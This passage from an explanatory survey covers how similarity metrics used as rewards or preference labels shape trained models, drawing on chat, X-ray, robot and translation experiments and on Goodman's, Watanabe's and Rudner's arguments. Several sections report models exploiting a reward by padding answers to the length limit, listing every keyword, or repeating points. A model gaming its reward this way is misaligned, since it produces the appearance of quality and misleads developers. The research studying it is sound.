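| Imitating the references, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU came within about a point of the reward model on two of the three models. The comparison with a random reward shows that not just any reward would have helped. BLEU beat imitation on Qwen2.5-7B, 44.6 to 40.0, but that lead disappears when imitation gets as many training steps. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is completely fair. Still, if training a model to copy the references works as well as scoring its answers against them, most of the benefit probably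 comes from the references.

The starting models also had a lot of room to improve. When asked for headlines about renewable energy, the original Qwen2.5-7B produced a programming exercise with some Korean in it. A metric can help such a model just by separating answers from non-answers.

In smaller experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues varied the metric and the references separately.

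| Reward | Author of the references | Average |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Tulu 3 | 45.3 |
| BLEU | Five sources together | 44.2 |
| BERTScore | Five sources together | 44.2 |
| BLEU combined with ROUGE-L | Five sources together | 41.6 |
| BLEU | o4-mini | 42.9 |
| BLEU | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| BLEU | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| BLEU | DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| BLEU | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

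With five references, the choice of metric changed the average by at most 2.6 points. With BLEU as the metric, the choice of references changed it by 10.7 points, but by only 4.1 when Gemini is excluded. These are single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

With Gemini's references, the model's average score barely changed, but its score on the WildBench test rose from 51.8 to 61.8 and its score on the ArenaHard test fell from 16.2 to 10.1. A likely reason is that Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens (words or word pieces), but the model could write at most 512 during training. BLEU's length penalty would leave a 300-token answer with only 29% of its score and a 512-token answer with 73%, so the reward may have pushed the model to write until it hit the limit. When there are several references, BLEU compares the answer's length with that of the reference closest in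 length, so one long reference does much less harm.

Agreement with users poorly predicted which references would work best in training. The correlation was 0.34, which Chang and colleagues call moderately strong, but it was calculated from only five reference authors. Training with references by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much weaker model than Claude, worked almost as well as training with Claude's.

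The choice of prompts mattered even more than the choice of references. Chang and colleagues chose the prompts on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. Training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring prompts gave an average of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 33.4 for the highest-scoring, which is below the starting model's average. The reward model did about equally well on prompts picked by BLEU and prompts picked by its own scores. So part of BLEU's success came from using it to choose the training prompts as well as to score the answers.

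### Differences behind similar averages

The models trained with BLEU and with the reward model had similar average scores but answered differently. The table describes the answers of the three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, with imitation limited to one pass.

| | BLEU reward | Reward model | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 686 | 554 | 947 |
| Answers with headings, bold text or similar formatting | 71.2% | 90.8% | 48.3% |
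| Refusals | 2.3% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Factuality, recent facts (FreshQA) | 60.5 | 60.7 | 45.0 |
| Factuality, long answers (LongFact) | 89.0 | 87.0 | 81.6 |
| Factuality, history (AskHistorians) | 54.2 | 50.5 | 51.4 |

The reward model led to almost twice as many refusals as BLEU. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-3B, at 3.7% against 0.6%, while the two were nearly equal on Llama. A company running a public help line and one selling a writing tool might want different refusal rates, but they can't tell from the average score which model they are getting.

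The factuality scores favour BLEU, but an answer can score well without answering the question. A program splits each answer into separate claims, checks them by web search, and combines the share of supported claims with their number. One question was how old the oldest living person is. The model trained with BLEU produced an answer that named a woman but didn't give her age. The answer included the claim that she was still alive in October 2023, which the program marked as unsupported, and claims that she had lived through the Great Depression and seen many technological advances. Most of its 19 claims counted as supported, so it got a good score.

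Some habits came from neither the metric nor the references. After training with BLEU, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. After training with the reward model, it began 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified slight tendencies the model already had.

They also compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B by hand, on 120 prompts. The two annotators were co-authors of the paper, but they had not set up the task or seen any outputs before. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the reward model's version in the remaining 47.5%, so it won more often than BLEU's unless there were very few ties. Where both annotators had a clear preference, they agreed only moderately more often than chance.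 The comparison makes a large difference in quality unlikely, but it is too small to show that the two models are equally good.

### A less favourable rerun

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested BLEU as a reward, with weaker results. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 prompts with references written by GPT-4o-mini. On five tests of open-ended answers, BLEU raised the average score from 11.6 to 31.6, while a random reward gave 12.6. But imitation reached 36.3 and a reward model reached 37.3.

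Their prompts were a random sample, which may explain much of the gap, since random prompts also lowered BLEU's result by almost five points in the earlier experiments. They also used a newer reward model. BLEU was a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it.

Their method shows that a small change to an overlap metric can ruin it. A language model first picks out the key points of the reference and a few keywords for each, about 15% of the text in all. For each key point, the program lists the keywords in the order they occur in the reference and in the candidate, including repeats. It then finds the longest series that both lists share in order and divides its length by that of the longer list. A second part of the reward checks style, such as length and formatting.

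Suppose a key point has four keywords, and a candidate uses each of them three times. The candidate's list has 12 entries, so it scores 4/12, or 0.33. A simpler rule that only measures the share of keywords that appear would give it a perfect score. When Jiang and colleagues switched to the simpler rule, the average for Qwen2.5-3B fell from 31.1 to 17.8, about the same as with no keyword reward (18.1). The model had learned to write very long answers that mentioned everything.

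*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model that writes critiques. Rewarding the model for recall of the points in human critiques led it to write far too many points, and a more balanced score later led it to repeat the same point.

### When the references are worse than the model

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a month after *BLEUBERI* and shares Yapei Chang as an author, reported a case in which similarity rewards did real damage. Its references came from Reddit answers, an older OpenAI model and web documents. Its starting models were the finished chat versions of Qwen2.5, which already answered questions well.

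They compared four rewards, including PrefBERT, a small network that predicts a quality rating from the reference and the candidate together. The table shows the share of answers rated at least 4 out of 5.

| Training | 1.5B model, rated by GPT-4 | 3B model, rated by GPT-4 | 3B model, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.9% | 53.2% | 37.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 8.8% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
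| BERTScore | 6.5% | 47.9% | 41.5% |
| PrefBERT | 65.4% | 70.7% | 51.0% |
| Reward model without references | 65.7% | 71.6% | 31.7% |
| Imitating the references | 14.6% | 14.1% | 13.4% |

Imitation's poor results suggest that many references were worse than what the models could already write. If so, moving a model's answers closer to the references makes them worse, whether the metric counts words or compares embeddings. On the Reddit questions, using BERTScore cut the smaller model's share of good answers from 49.2% to 0.9%.

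With the same references, switching the metric from BERTScore to PrefBERT gave the smaller model ten times as many good answers. PrefBERT learned from quality ratings, so unlike a pure similarity measure, it can give a high score to an answer that improves on the reference.

The human ratings are less dramatic. Four of the authors rated answers to 150 prompts and found the 3B models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore about as good as the starting model. They disliked the version trained on the reward model, whose answers averaged 710 words. The published total for PrefBERT, 51.0%, is lower than its result on each of the three datasets (55% to 60%), so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

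Li and colleagues describe the answers from the ROUGE-L and BERTScore models as generic and sometimes repetitive. When asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, these models tended to define each technology instead. Both rewards rose little during training, which may mean they barely separated good answers from bad. Because GRPO rescales the scores within each group of answers, tiny, accidental differences can become strong training signals.

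### BERTScore labels for preference pairs

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) is the most direct test of using BERTScore to build preference data. The task is to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal representation of it, so the original text is the natural reference. The researchers scored 240,000 candidate reconstructions with BERTScore, built 18,295 pairs of one high-scoring and one low-scoring candidate, and trained a model on the pairs with DPO.

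BERTScore itself hardly changed, and the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the original's gist and detail. Pairs labelled by a language model that judged either gist or detail improved both gist and detail, even though they lowered BERTScore. Poor references can't explain this result, because the reference was the text the model had to recover. BERTScore apparently didn't separate candidates that kept the facts from candidates that merely resembled the original, and embeddings can place even a statement and its opposite close together.

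Developers still use BERTScore for open-ended answers. For example, *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses it with the same encoder to reward role-play answers. Whether switching from word overlap to embeddings matters can depend on what the developer wants to control. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards a model when its answers within a group resemble one another. Replacing BLEU with BERTScore left agreement in content about the same but allowed more varied phrasing.

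### Comparing questions instead of answers

The user's instruction can serve as the reference, which avoids the need for a reference answer. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, give a small language model only the answer and ask it to guess the instruction. The score is the similarity between the guess and the real instruction. If someone asks which animal symbolises the United States and the answer is "pandas", the guess will probably be a question about China, so the answer will score low.

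They tested seven alternatives to their default metric, which counts shared single words. The task was to pick the best of four answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Similarity between the two instructions | Best answer found |
|---|---|
| Shared words (F1) | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
| Score from a larger language model (Qwen3-32B) | 31.8% |
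| Similarity of whole-text embeddings (RoBERTa) | 27.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that word-level metrics beat embeddings. Only the simplest one beat BERTScore, though, and by just 1.3 points.

Their explanation is specific to instructions, which are short and depend on exact words. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings, but swapping one for the other changes the request. Suppose the real instruction is "List three causes of the French Revolution" and the guess is "Give an overview of the French Revolution, focusing on its causes". Ignoring articles, the instruction has six words, the guess has nine, and they share four, so the F1 score is $2 \times 4 / (6 + 9) \approx 0.53$. The low score is useful because the answer behind the guess covered more than the user asked for. F1 would be too strict for comparing two long answers, which can say the same thing in different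 words.

This method mainly favours answers that stay on topic. Averaged over 13 small models, it found the best answer 59.6% of the time when the others were off topic, but only 27.9% on factual accuracy and 27.2% on mathematics. One can usually infer the same equation from a wrong solution as from a correct one. Wang and colleagues left out questions that a model should refuse, because the method would rank the answer that complies higher.

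## What the cases share, and when a metric is a value judgment

The experiments on traffic, robots, images, X-ray reports and language mostly have the same design. Researchers take one starting model, change how a program scores its outputs, and see what the model does after training. The table compares the main results, and its last column depends mostly on whether the researchers measured the outcome with something other than the metrics used to make the labels.

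| Case | Reference | Metrics compared | What changed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Tian and Goel | Recorded drive | Position error; five weighted features | Position labels lowered realism from 0.721 to 0.714, feature labels raised it to 0.739 | Moderate: the realism score shares features with the metric |
| Robot tasks, Luu and colleagues | Human demonstrations | Three ways of matching videos, each with two ways of scoring segments | Success at lifting a cube ranged from 20.7% to 96.7% | Strong: success does not depend on the metric, though the robots were simulated |
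| Robot handling, Tian, Wu and colleagues | Demonstrations | Distances from four encoders | Good attempts with a bag of chips ranged from 10% to 70% | Suggestive: a large gap, but only 15 attempts each |
| Photo restoration, Algarni and Ju | Original photograph | Closeness scores; appearance scores | PSNR of 24.86 against 20.91 | Strong on direction: scores left out of the labels moved the same way |
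| Captions, Cho and colleagues | Human captions, or the picture itself | CIDEr; CLIP with a grammar score | Captions covered 21.8% of background words instead of 13.1% | Fairly strong: annotators also preferred the CLIP captions, on 50 pictures |
| Chest X-rays, Hein and colleagues | Radiologist's report | GREEN; BERTScore | F1 for pneumonia of 0.325 against 0.066 in the newer model | Moderate: a separate measure, but one training run each |
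| Translation, Xu and colleagues, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | Human translation, or only the source sentence | CometKiwi; xCOMET; chrF | Little difference between the two neural metrics, but chrF labels lowered both neural scores out of English | Weak: nobody compared the differently labelled models by hand |
| Chat, Chang and colleagues | Answers by people or other models | BLEU; BERTScore | Same average score (44.2), while changing the references moved it by up to 10.7 points | Moderate: single runs, with a language model as judge |

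Changing the metric sometimes had no measurable effect, and in the most extreme case it made the difference between a robot that usually failed and one that nearly always succeeded. No kind of metric was best in every case. Word overlap did well for chat and badly for translation, and BERTScore labels improved one X-ray model's findings but made another much worse at reporting pneumonia.

### Where the choices enter

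A feature's weight, units and spread all affect how much it counts. Weights get the most attention because someone has to set them explicitly, but differences in units and spread are probably why CIDEr dominated CLIP in a simple sum.

When a metric is invariant to a difference, it gives that difference zero weight, usually without anyone deciding that it should. No developer wanted the encoder to barely register a brown block on a brown table. Ignoring the order of events is also an invariance, which is harmless when comparing X-ray reports but not when judging how a robot washes a cup.

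How a metric averages scores determines how many small improvements make up for one serious failure. In the traffic metric, eight seconds of driving slightly too slowly can outweigh a half-second collision. For X-rays, averaging over patients instead of over diseases hides a model's failure to report rare findings.

The choice of reference can matter more than all of these. Picking the shortest demonstrations as references favours speed, and taking reference answers from a cautious chat model favours refusals.

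### Mistakes, over-optimization and disagreement

People who object to a label may mean different things. One way to distinguish their objections is to imagine showing both candidates to people who know the task and understand each output's consequences.

If nearly everyone would pick the candidate that the program rejected, the metric is a poor measure of a goal people agree on. Everyone wants the robot to lift the cube, so labels that make it fail four times out of five are bad labels. The same goes for BERTScore labels that failed to help a model recover the facts of a text, and for position error as a measure of realistic traffic. Better measurement would solve these problems.

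Over-optimization looks different because people would agree with most of the labels on the starting model's outputs. Training then produces outputs on which the metric no longer matches people's judgments. The reports chosen using GREEN were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but the trained model began to repeat itself. Captions from models trained on CLIP scores became more detailed but ungrammatical. Developers can train less, or check the labels again on new outputs.

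In other cases, informed people would still disagree about which candidate is better after seeing both. Some users don't mind a gripper inside their cup, while others do. One owner of an old photograph wants an attractive print, while another wants nothing invented. Image search and a blind reader need different captions, and a help line and a writing tool may need different refusal rates. More accurate measurement won't settle these disagreements, so anyone who chooses a metric to produce the label is in effect taking a side. This is the clearest sense in which choosing a metric is a value judgment.

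Several cases fit more than one of these categories. BLEURT overrated the sentence about the hotel before any model had trained on its scores. Whether that counts as a flaw in the metric or as over-optimization depends on which outputs the metric was supposed to handle. In the traffic case, setting the weight on collisions is mostly a technical question once a company has said what the simulator is for, even though it looks like a value judgment.

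The pneumonia case mixes an error with a value judgment. Any clinician would call it a mistake for a model to almost stop reporting pneumonia correctly. But a model that mentions possible infection more often will find more cases and also raise more false alarms, and clinicians can reasonably disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra case found. Translation has a similar mixture. When the source leaves a doctor's gender open, scoring the masculine form higher is an error because nothing in the text supports it. But competent translators differ on whether to use a neutral form, alternate between masculine and feminine forms, or give both.

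### Goodman: similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argues in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that we convey very little by calling two things similar until we name the respects in which they are similar. At an airport, a spectator may compare suitcases by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquids and a third holds a bright red one. The first two look most alike, but the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye, so a thirsty person would group the first with the third.

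Goodman adds that once someone names the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes superfluous. Two suitcases that are "similar in weighing 20 kilos" simply both weigh 20 kilos. Likewise, "this simulation is closest to the human drive" summarizes a list of differences in collisions, clearances and speeds, with a weight on each, though it sounds like a single fact about driving.

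Even when only one feature is compared, there is a choice about how to measure similarity. Goodman asks whether middle C might be more like the C above it than like a nearby note, even though the nearby note is closer in frequency. He accepts that laboratory comparisons can produce a standard measure of similarity for a quality such as pitch or colour, but he thinks the results create that measure rather than reflect an existing one. He also thinks they give no constant measure of overall similarity between objects. Researchers fitted metrics such as LPIPS and DreamSim to people's judgments under particular viewing conditions, so these metrics are open to the same doubt outside those conditions.

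Psychologists also found that similarity depends on context. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) cites an earlier argument that a feature's weight varies with the task, so there is no unique answer to how similar two objects are.

The argument shows that a similarity score means nothing without its specification, but not that all specifications are equally good. Goodman himself says that similarity is clear enough when context confines it, and a task often provides that context. For example, if someone asks for water, the glasses should be compared by whether they hold water.

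### The ugly duckling theorem

Counting all respects equally does not let a developer avoid choosing among them. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that equal counting makes a duckling and a swan exactly as similar as two different swans, and he named the result after Andersen's ugly duckling.

Suppose a radiologist's X-ray report, R, is compared with two candidate reports. Candidate A mentions a collapsed lung, as R does, but in its own words. Candidate B copies a phrase from R but leaves out the collapsed lung. The two features are mentioning the collapsed lung and containing the phrase. Combining them with "and", "or" and "not" yields seven properties that at least one of the three reports has.

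| Property | R | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the collapsed lung | yes | yes | no |
| Copies the phrase | yes | no | yes |
| Does at least one of these | yes | yes | yes |
| Does both | yes | no | no |
| Mentions the lung but does not copy the phrase | no | yes | no |
| Copies the phrase but does not mention the lung | no | no | yes |
| Does exactly one of these | no | yes | yes |

R and A share two properties, the first and the third. R and B also share two, the second and the third. A and B share two as well. A program that counted every property equally would find a tie and could not label the pair.

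The general proof is short. With $n$ distinguishable objects, each property corresponds to the set of objects that have it. A property that two given objects share must include both of them, while each of the other $n-2$ objects may be in or out. That leaves

$$2^{n-2}$$

shared properties, whichever two objects one picks. For $n = 3$ the number is 2.

Excluding properties that seem artificial, such as "does exactly one of these", doesn't necessarily make some pairs of objects more similar than others. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, considers several ways to exclude them. If one drops only the properties that nothing has, any two objects still share a third of the properties that either of them has. If one keeps only the most specific properties, each object has just one and shares it with nothing, so every similarity is zero. Blumson argues that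 the philosopher David Armstrong's well-known proposal, which allows properties to be combined with "and" but not with "or" or "not", has the same result.

He solves this by keeping all the properties and giving them different weights. Philosophers disagree about what such weights would reflect. Goodman thought they reflect importance to somebody, while David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others. If Lewis is right, there might be a correct weighting that does not depend on anyone's interests. That would probably not help a hospital, where a collapsed lung matters more than a copied phrase because the patient may need treatment, regardless of which property is more natural.

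Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, grouped the ugly duckling theorem with Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour word "grue", as cases where the result depends on the logic and language one starts from. For preference data, the theorem rules out a metric without assumptions, but it doesn't imply that those assumptions are moral. For example, a rule that ignores the colour of a robot's gripper also assigns weights, but it can be defended without appealing to ethics.

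### What a wrong label costs

Richard Rudner (1953) makes a different argument, based on the risk of error, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He points out that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

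A preference label also accepts a hypothesis, namely that one candidate is better than the other. Suppose that candidate A, which may have missed a collapsed lung, is the better report with probability $p$. Wrongly preferring A costs $c_A$, because it teaches the model to leave findings out. Wrongly preferring B costs $c_B$, because it teaches the model to raise false alarms. Preferring A has the lower expected cost if

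$$(1-p)\,c_A < p\,c_B, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_B}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If teaching the model to omit findings is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 90%. A program that always prefers the likelier winner treats both mistakes as equally bad, whether or not anyone thought about it. Rudner says his claim is about what accepting a hypothesis requires, not about what each scientist consciously does. He thinks that leaving such decisions to habit puts part of the scientific method out of control.

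One objection is that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide. The equivalent for preference data would be labels that record a probability instead of a winner. Rudner answers that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. His reply is not fully convincing, since being 70% confident in a hypothesis differs from accepting a claim about that confidence. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends a stronger version for scientists who advise governments, based on the form in which they have to communicate their results. Preference labels raise a similar issue, because the program has to record each judgment in some form. Even probabilistic labels need a noise scale that somebody has to set.

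The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin wanted the people who apply the science to weigh such harms. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), replies that scientists also risk error when they choose methods and classify data, before they have a result to hand over, and that the people who use the results never see these choices. Her main example is close to preference labelling. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, and regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven experts working under newly revised standards disagreed so much that they settled the classifications by majority vote.

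Someone who classifies every borderline slide as harmless will miss some tumours and make dioxin look safer than it is, while classifying them all as cancer will make it look more dangerous than it is and may burden industry with needless rules. Larger experiments would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about 3 million dollars. Developers who drop uncertain pairs face a similar limit, since a stricter cut-off gives more accurate labels but fewer of them.

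Douglas considers hiding the dose from the pathologists, which would help if errors were equally common in all groups, because they would then largely cancel out in the comparison. But most of the borderline slides came from the two highest doses, and pathologists could recognise these slides by other liver damage. Errors in preference labels also do less harm when they are spread evenly. A metric that is wrong at random mostly adds noise, while one that consistently penalises cautious remarks about infection pushes the model away from making them.

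Inductive risk therefore applies to some cases that looked purely technical. Two hospitals can agree completely on what a correct report is and still want different labels when the metric's result is uncertain. The argument applies less to the robot handling a bag of chips. A user who wants the robot to hold the bag by the edge is not estimating an uncertain fact, so the difficulty is choosing whose preference to use.

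### Who should choose the metric?

Researchers on fairness have faced that difficulty directly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, study programs that sort people, for example to decide who sees which credit card offer. Their principle is that similar people should get similar treatment. Let $d(x,y)$ be the distance between two people, from 0 to 1, and let $M(x)$ and $M(y)$ be their chances of each outcome. The rule is

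$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x,y)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of chances are. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

The result then depends on the metric $d$. Dwork and colleagues say it should ideally express the truth about who is similar for the task, and otherwise the best approximation society has agreed on. They want the metric to be public and open to discussion and revision. They expect that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, so the company doing the sorting would not choose it alone.

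They also describe a disagreement that more data might not settle. On one view of affirmative action, test results understate the potential of people who had fewer opportunities, so the strongest applicants from a disadvantaged group should count as similar to the strongest applicants from elsewhere, even if their scores differ. People who accept this view and people who reject it would use different metrics on the same applicants.

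The proposal needs some adjustment for preference data. In Dwork and colleagues' scheme, the metric only limits what a company may do, so two lenders can use the same metric while one looks for customers with good credit and the other for customers with poor credit. In preference data, the metric supplies the goal itself, which strengthens the case for publishing it. Closeness also counts as quality in preference data. A program that labels X-ray reports is built on the assumption that a report is better the more it resembles the radiologist's, whereas the fairness rule doesn't imply that an applicant who resembles a successful one is better.

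Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying access to a suitable metric is among the hardest parts of their framework. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of a company comparing applicants who have a bachelor's or a master's degree and some work experience. It is hard to say which applicants are most similar, let alone how similar they are, and the paper concludes that the approach is unsuitable without a trustworthy metric.

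Publishing a metric's weights can also leave important details unclear. Tian and Goel published their five weights, but the list is consistent with two calculations that give opposite labels for a half-second collision.

*Fairness Through Awareness* also suggests offering users a menu of metrics, but questions whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different people. For a household robot it plainly can, since one person's robot can hold a bag by the edge without affecting anyone else's. The adjustable X-ray model is less simple, because the radiologist would set the weights but the patient would bear the consequences of a missed finding. A public process seems most useful in cases like this, where the person choosing the metric is not the person it affects.

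### Agreement, human labels and references

Developers have some good replies, the most practical being that reasonable metrics often give much the same result, as BLEU and BERTScore did for chat. Debating the choice would then waste time. But agreement is reassuring only if the metrics have different weaknesses. Most of the translation metrics shared a bias towards masculine forms, and any two chat metrics will give a refusal a high score if they use the same refusal as their reference.

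Another reply is that human labels also contain value judgments. The rat slides show this even for trained experts working on what looks like a factual question. A metric also has advantages over people, because it applies the same rule to every pair and a developer can change a weight and relabel the whole dataset overnight. But using a metric loses the record of disagreement. When seven pathologists split four to three, the split is evidence that the slide was doubtful, and a hard label from a metric includes no such evidence.

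The best reply is that a reference narrows the options, since someone competent has already decided how to handle this junction or this X-ray. Tian and Goel rely on a version of this argument from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour. A model that encounters the same situations as often as a human does should come close to doing what the human wanted. In the simplest case, where the driver's goal is a weighted sum of the measured features, a candidate that matches the drive on every feature is as good as the drive whatever the weights are, so nobody needs to know them.

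This holds only when a candidate matches the reference perfectly on features that include everything the driver cared about. Real candidates all differ from the reference, and the reference does not show which differences are worse. The robot's demonstrator kept to the path and held the cup level, so the program cannot learn from the demonstration whether straying 10 cm from the path is worse than tilting the cup 8 degrees.

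### When the choice of metric matters

The choice matters most when candidates trade one good against another. Suppose the distance is a weighted sum, with $\delta_k$ for the difference from the reference on feature $k$ and positive weights $w_k$. The program prefers A if

$$\sum_k w_k\big(\delta_k^{B} - \delta_k^{A}\big) > 0$$

If A is at least as close as B on every feature, and closer on at least one, any positive weights give the same label. If each feature independently had an equal chance of favouring A or B, one candidate would be closer on every feature in half of pairs with two features, but in only one pair in 16 with five. The share of doubtful labels is smaller than this suggests, because real features are correlated and many labels for pairs where neither candidate is closer on every feature would flip only under extreme weights.

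This helps explain why the metric mattered so little for some chat models. When a model often misses the question altogether, the better answer tends to be better in most respects. As the model improves, more of the choices are between answers with different strengths. The metric therefore probably matters more for good models than for poor ones, although none of the experiments tested this directly.

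Strong optimization turns small differences between metrics into large differences between the trained models. In the idealised case from the first section, training multiplies the odds between two candidates by $e^{\Delta d/(\beta s)}$, where $\Delta d$ is the gap in their distances, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model and $s$ is the noise in the labels. If a metric places the feminine form of a translation 0.1 farther from the reference than the masculine one, and $\beta s$ is 1, the odds of the masculine form rise by about 11%. With the same metric and a $\beta s$ of 0.02, they rise 148-fold, and the feminine form almost disappears.

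Features that the metric omits matter when they are correlated with features it includes. Suppose a robot is trained with a metric that measures only speed. Half of its attempts are fast and half are slow, and it spills coffee in 30% of the fast ones and 10% of the slow ones, or 20% overall. Training that makes every attempt fast raises the spill rate to 30%, even though fast attempts are no more likely to cause spills than before. An omitted quality can therefore get worse even when training treats equally fast attempts alike. This may be why traffic models trained only on comfort had more collisions. A metric can safely leave out spills only if they are equally common in fast and slow attempts, and a developer who never measures spills cannot tell whether they are.

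## Auditing the metric and its labels before training

A developer who finds a bad metric before training can fix it and run the labelling program again. After training, the metric's effect is mixed up with the effects of the starting model, the training settings and chance. Some checks on the labels take a few minutes of computing and others take days of human work, and each misses some kinds of mistake.

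### Counting reversed pairs

The easiest check is to score the same candidates again and count how many pairs get the opposite label. The second scoring can use a different metric, such as BERTScore instead of GREEN, or the same metric with a different weight, unit or reference.

Metrics that correlate highly can still disagree on many labels. For two candidates with the same input, let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the differences between their scores on the two metrics. The label reverses when $D_1$ and $D_2$ have opposite signs. If they are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation $r$, this happens with probability

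$$P(\text{reversal}) = \frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

This follows from treating each pair as a random point in a round cloud centred on the origin of a plane. Each metric corresponds to a direction in the plane, and its label depends on which side of the line through the origin perpendicular to that direction the point falls. If the two directions are an angle $\theta$ apart, the correlation is $\cos\theta$. The two lines cut the plane into four wedges, and the labels differ in two of them, each with an angle of $\theta$, so the metrics disagree on a fraction $2\theta/2\pi = \theta/\pi$ of pairs.

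| Correlation of the score differences | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% |

The correlation has to be computed from differences between candidates for the same input. Correlations over a whole dataset are usually higher, because some inputs are easy and their candidates score well on every metric. Suppose differences between inputs account for four fifths of the variance in each metric's scores and affect both metrics identically, but the two metrics' scores for candidates within an input correlate at only 0.5. The overall correlation is then $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, which suggests that 14% of labels would reverse, when the true figure is 33%.

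Many reversals occur in pairs that the first metric scores almost equally. At a correlation of 0.75, the second metric reverses 45% of the pairs whose gap on the first metric is a tenth of a standard deviation, 13% of those with a gap of one standard deviation and 1% of those with a gap of two. Reversals will therefore be much rarer if the program pairs the best candidate with the worst than if it pairs candidates at random, so a developer should count them among the pairs chosen for training.

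A high reversal rate doesn't necessarily lead to different models, because reversals that go in both directions partly cancel out in training. The small versions of CometKiwi and xCOMET have a rank correlation of about 0.50, at which they would disagree on roughly a third of random pairs of translations. Yet training on labels from the larger version of either raised scores on both.

It therefore helps to check whether the reversals mostly go the same way. Suppose two metrics disagree on 300 pairs of X-ray reports in which only one report mentions a possible infection. If the first metric ranks the report without the mention higher in about 150 pairs, the disagreement has little to do with mentioning infection, but if it does so in 240, the choice of metric will affect how often the model mentions infection.

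Someone who knows the task then has to read a sample of the pairs that the two metrics rank in opposite order, beginning with those where both metrics show a large gap. The reading takes most of the time, since computing a word-overlap score for thousands of pairs takes seconds. Even if a radiologist reads 200 random pairs without finding a particular fault, that fault could still affect up to about 1.5% of all pairs.

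The check cannot find a mistake that both metrics make, for example because they share an encoder or a reference.

### Same words, opposite meaning

To find shared mistakes, a developer needs test cases with a known right answer. One way to make them is to write two variants of a reference, one that rearranges its words to change the meaning and one that paraphrases it. For example, the reference might be an X-ray report that reads "No pneumothorax. Small effusion on the left." A second report, "Small pneumothorax on the left. No effusion", uses the same seven words, so a metric that counts single words gives it a perfect score. A third, "Lungs fully expanded, a little fluid on the left", is correct but shares only three words with the reference.

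*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) uses 875 test cases of this kind, which it calls hard triplets. The paper is about public deliberation on platforms such as Polis and Remesh, where people write their opinions on a political question and vote on each other's. If distances between embeddings reflected agreement, organisers could use them to group participants or predict how someone would vote on a new statement.

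In one triplet, the original statement says that something should be legal because religion has "no place in politics". One variant says it should be illegal and religion has "a place" in politics. The other variant supports the original opinion in different words. A standard encoder, Sentence-T5-XL, rated the opposing variant as more similar to the original (0.87) than the agreeing one (0.82).

Blair and colleagues explain such errors by splitting the embedding into two parts. They assume that some directions in the embedding space carry a person's stance and values, and that the remaining directions carry nuisance, such as wording and style. Let $a$ be the embedding of the original statement, $p$ that of the statement its author would prefer and $n$ that of the other. All have length one, so their products are cosines. With $S$ for the stance part and $T$ for the rest, the margin by which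 the right statement wins is

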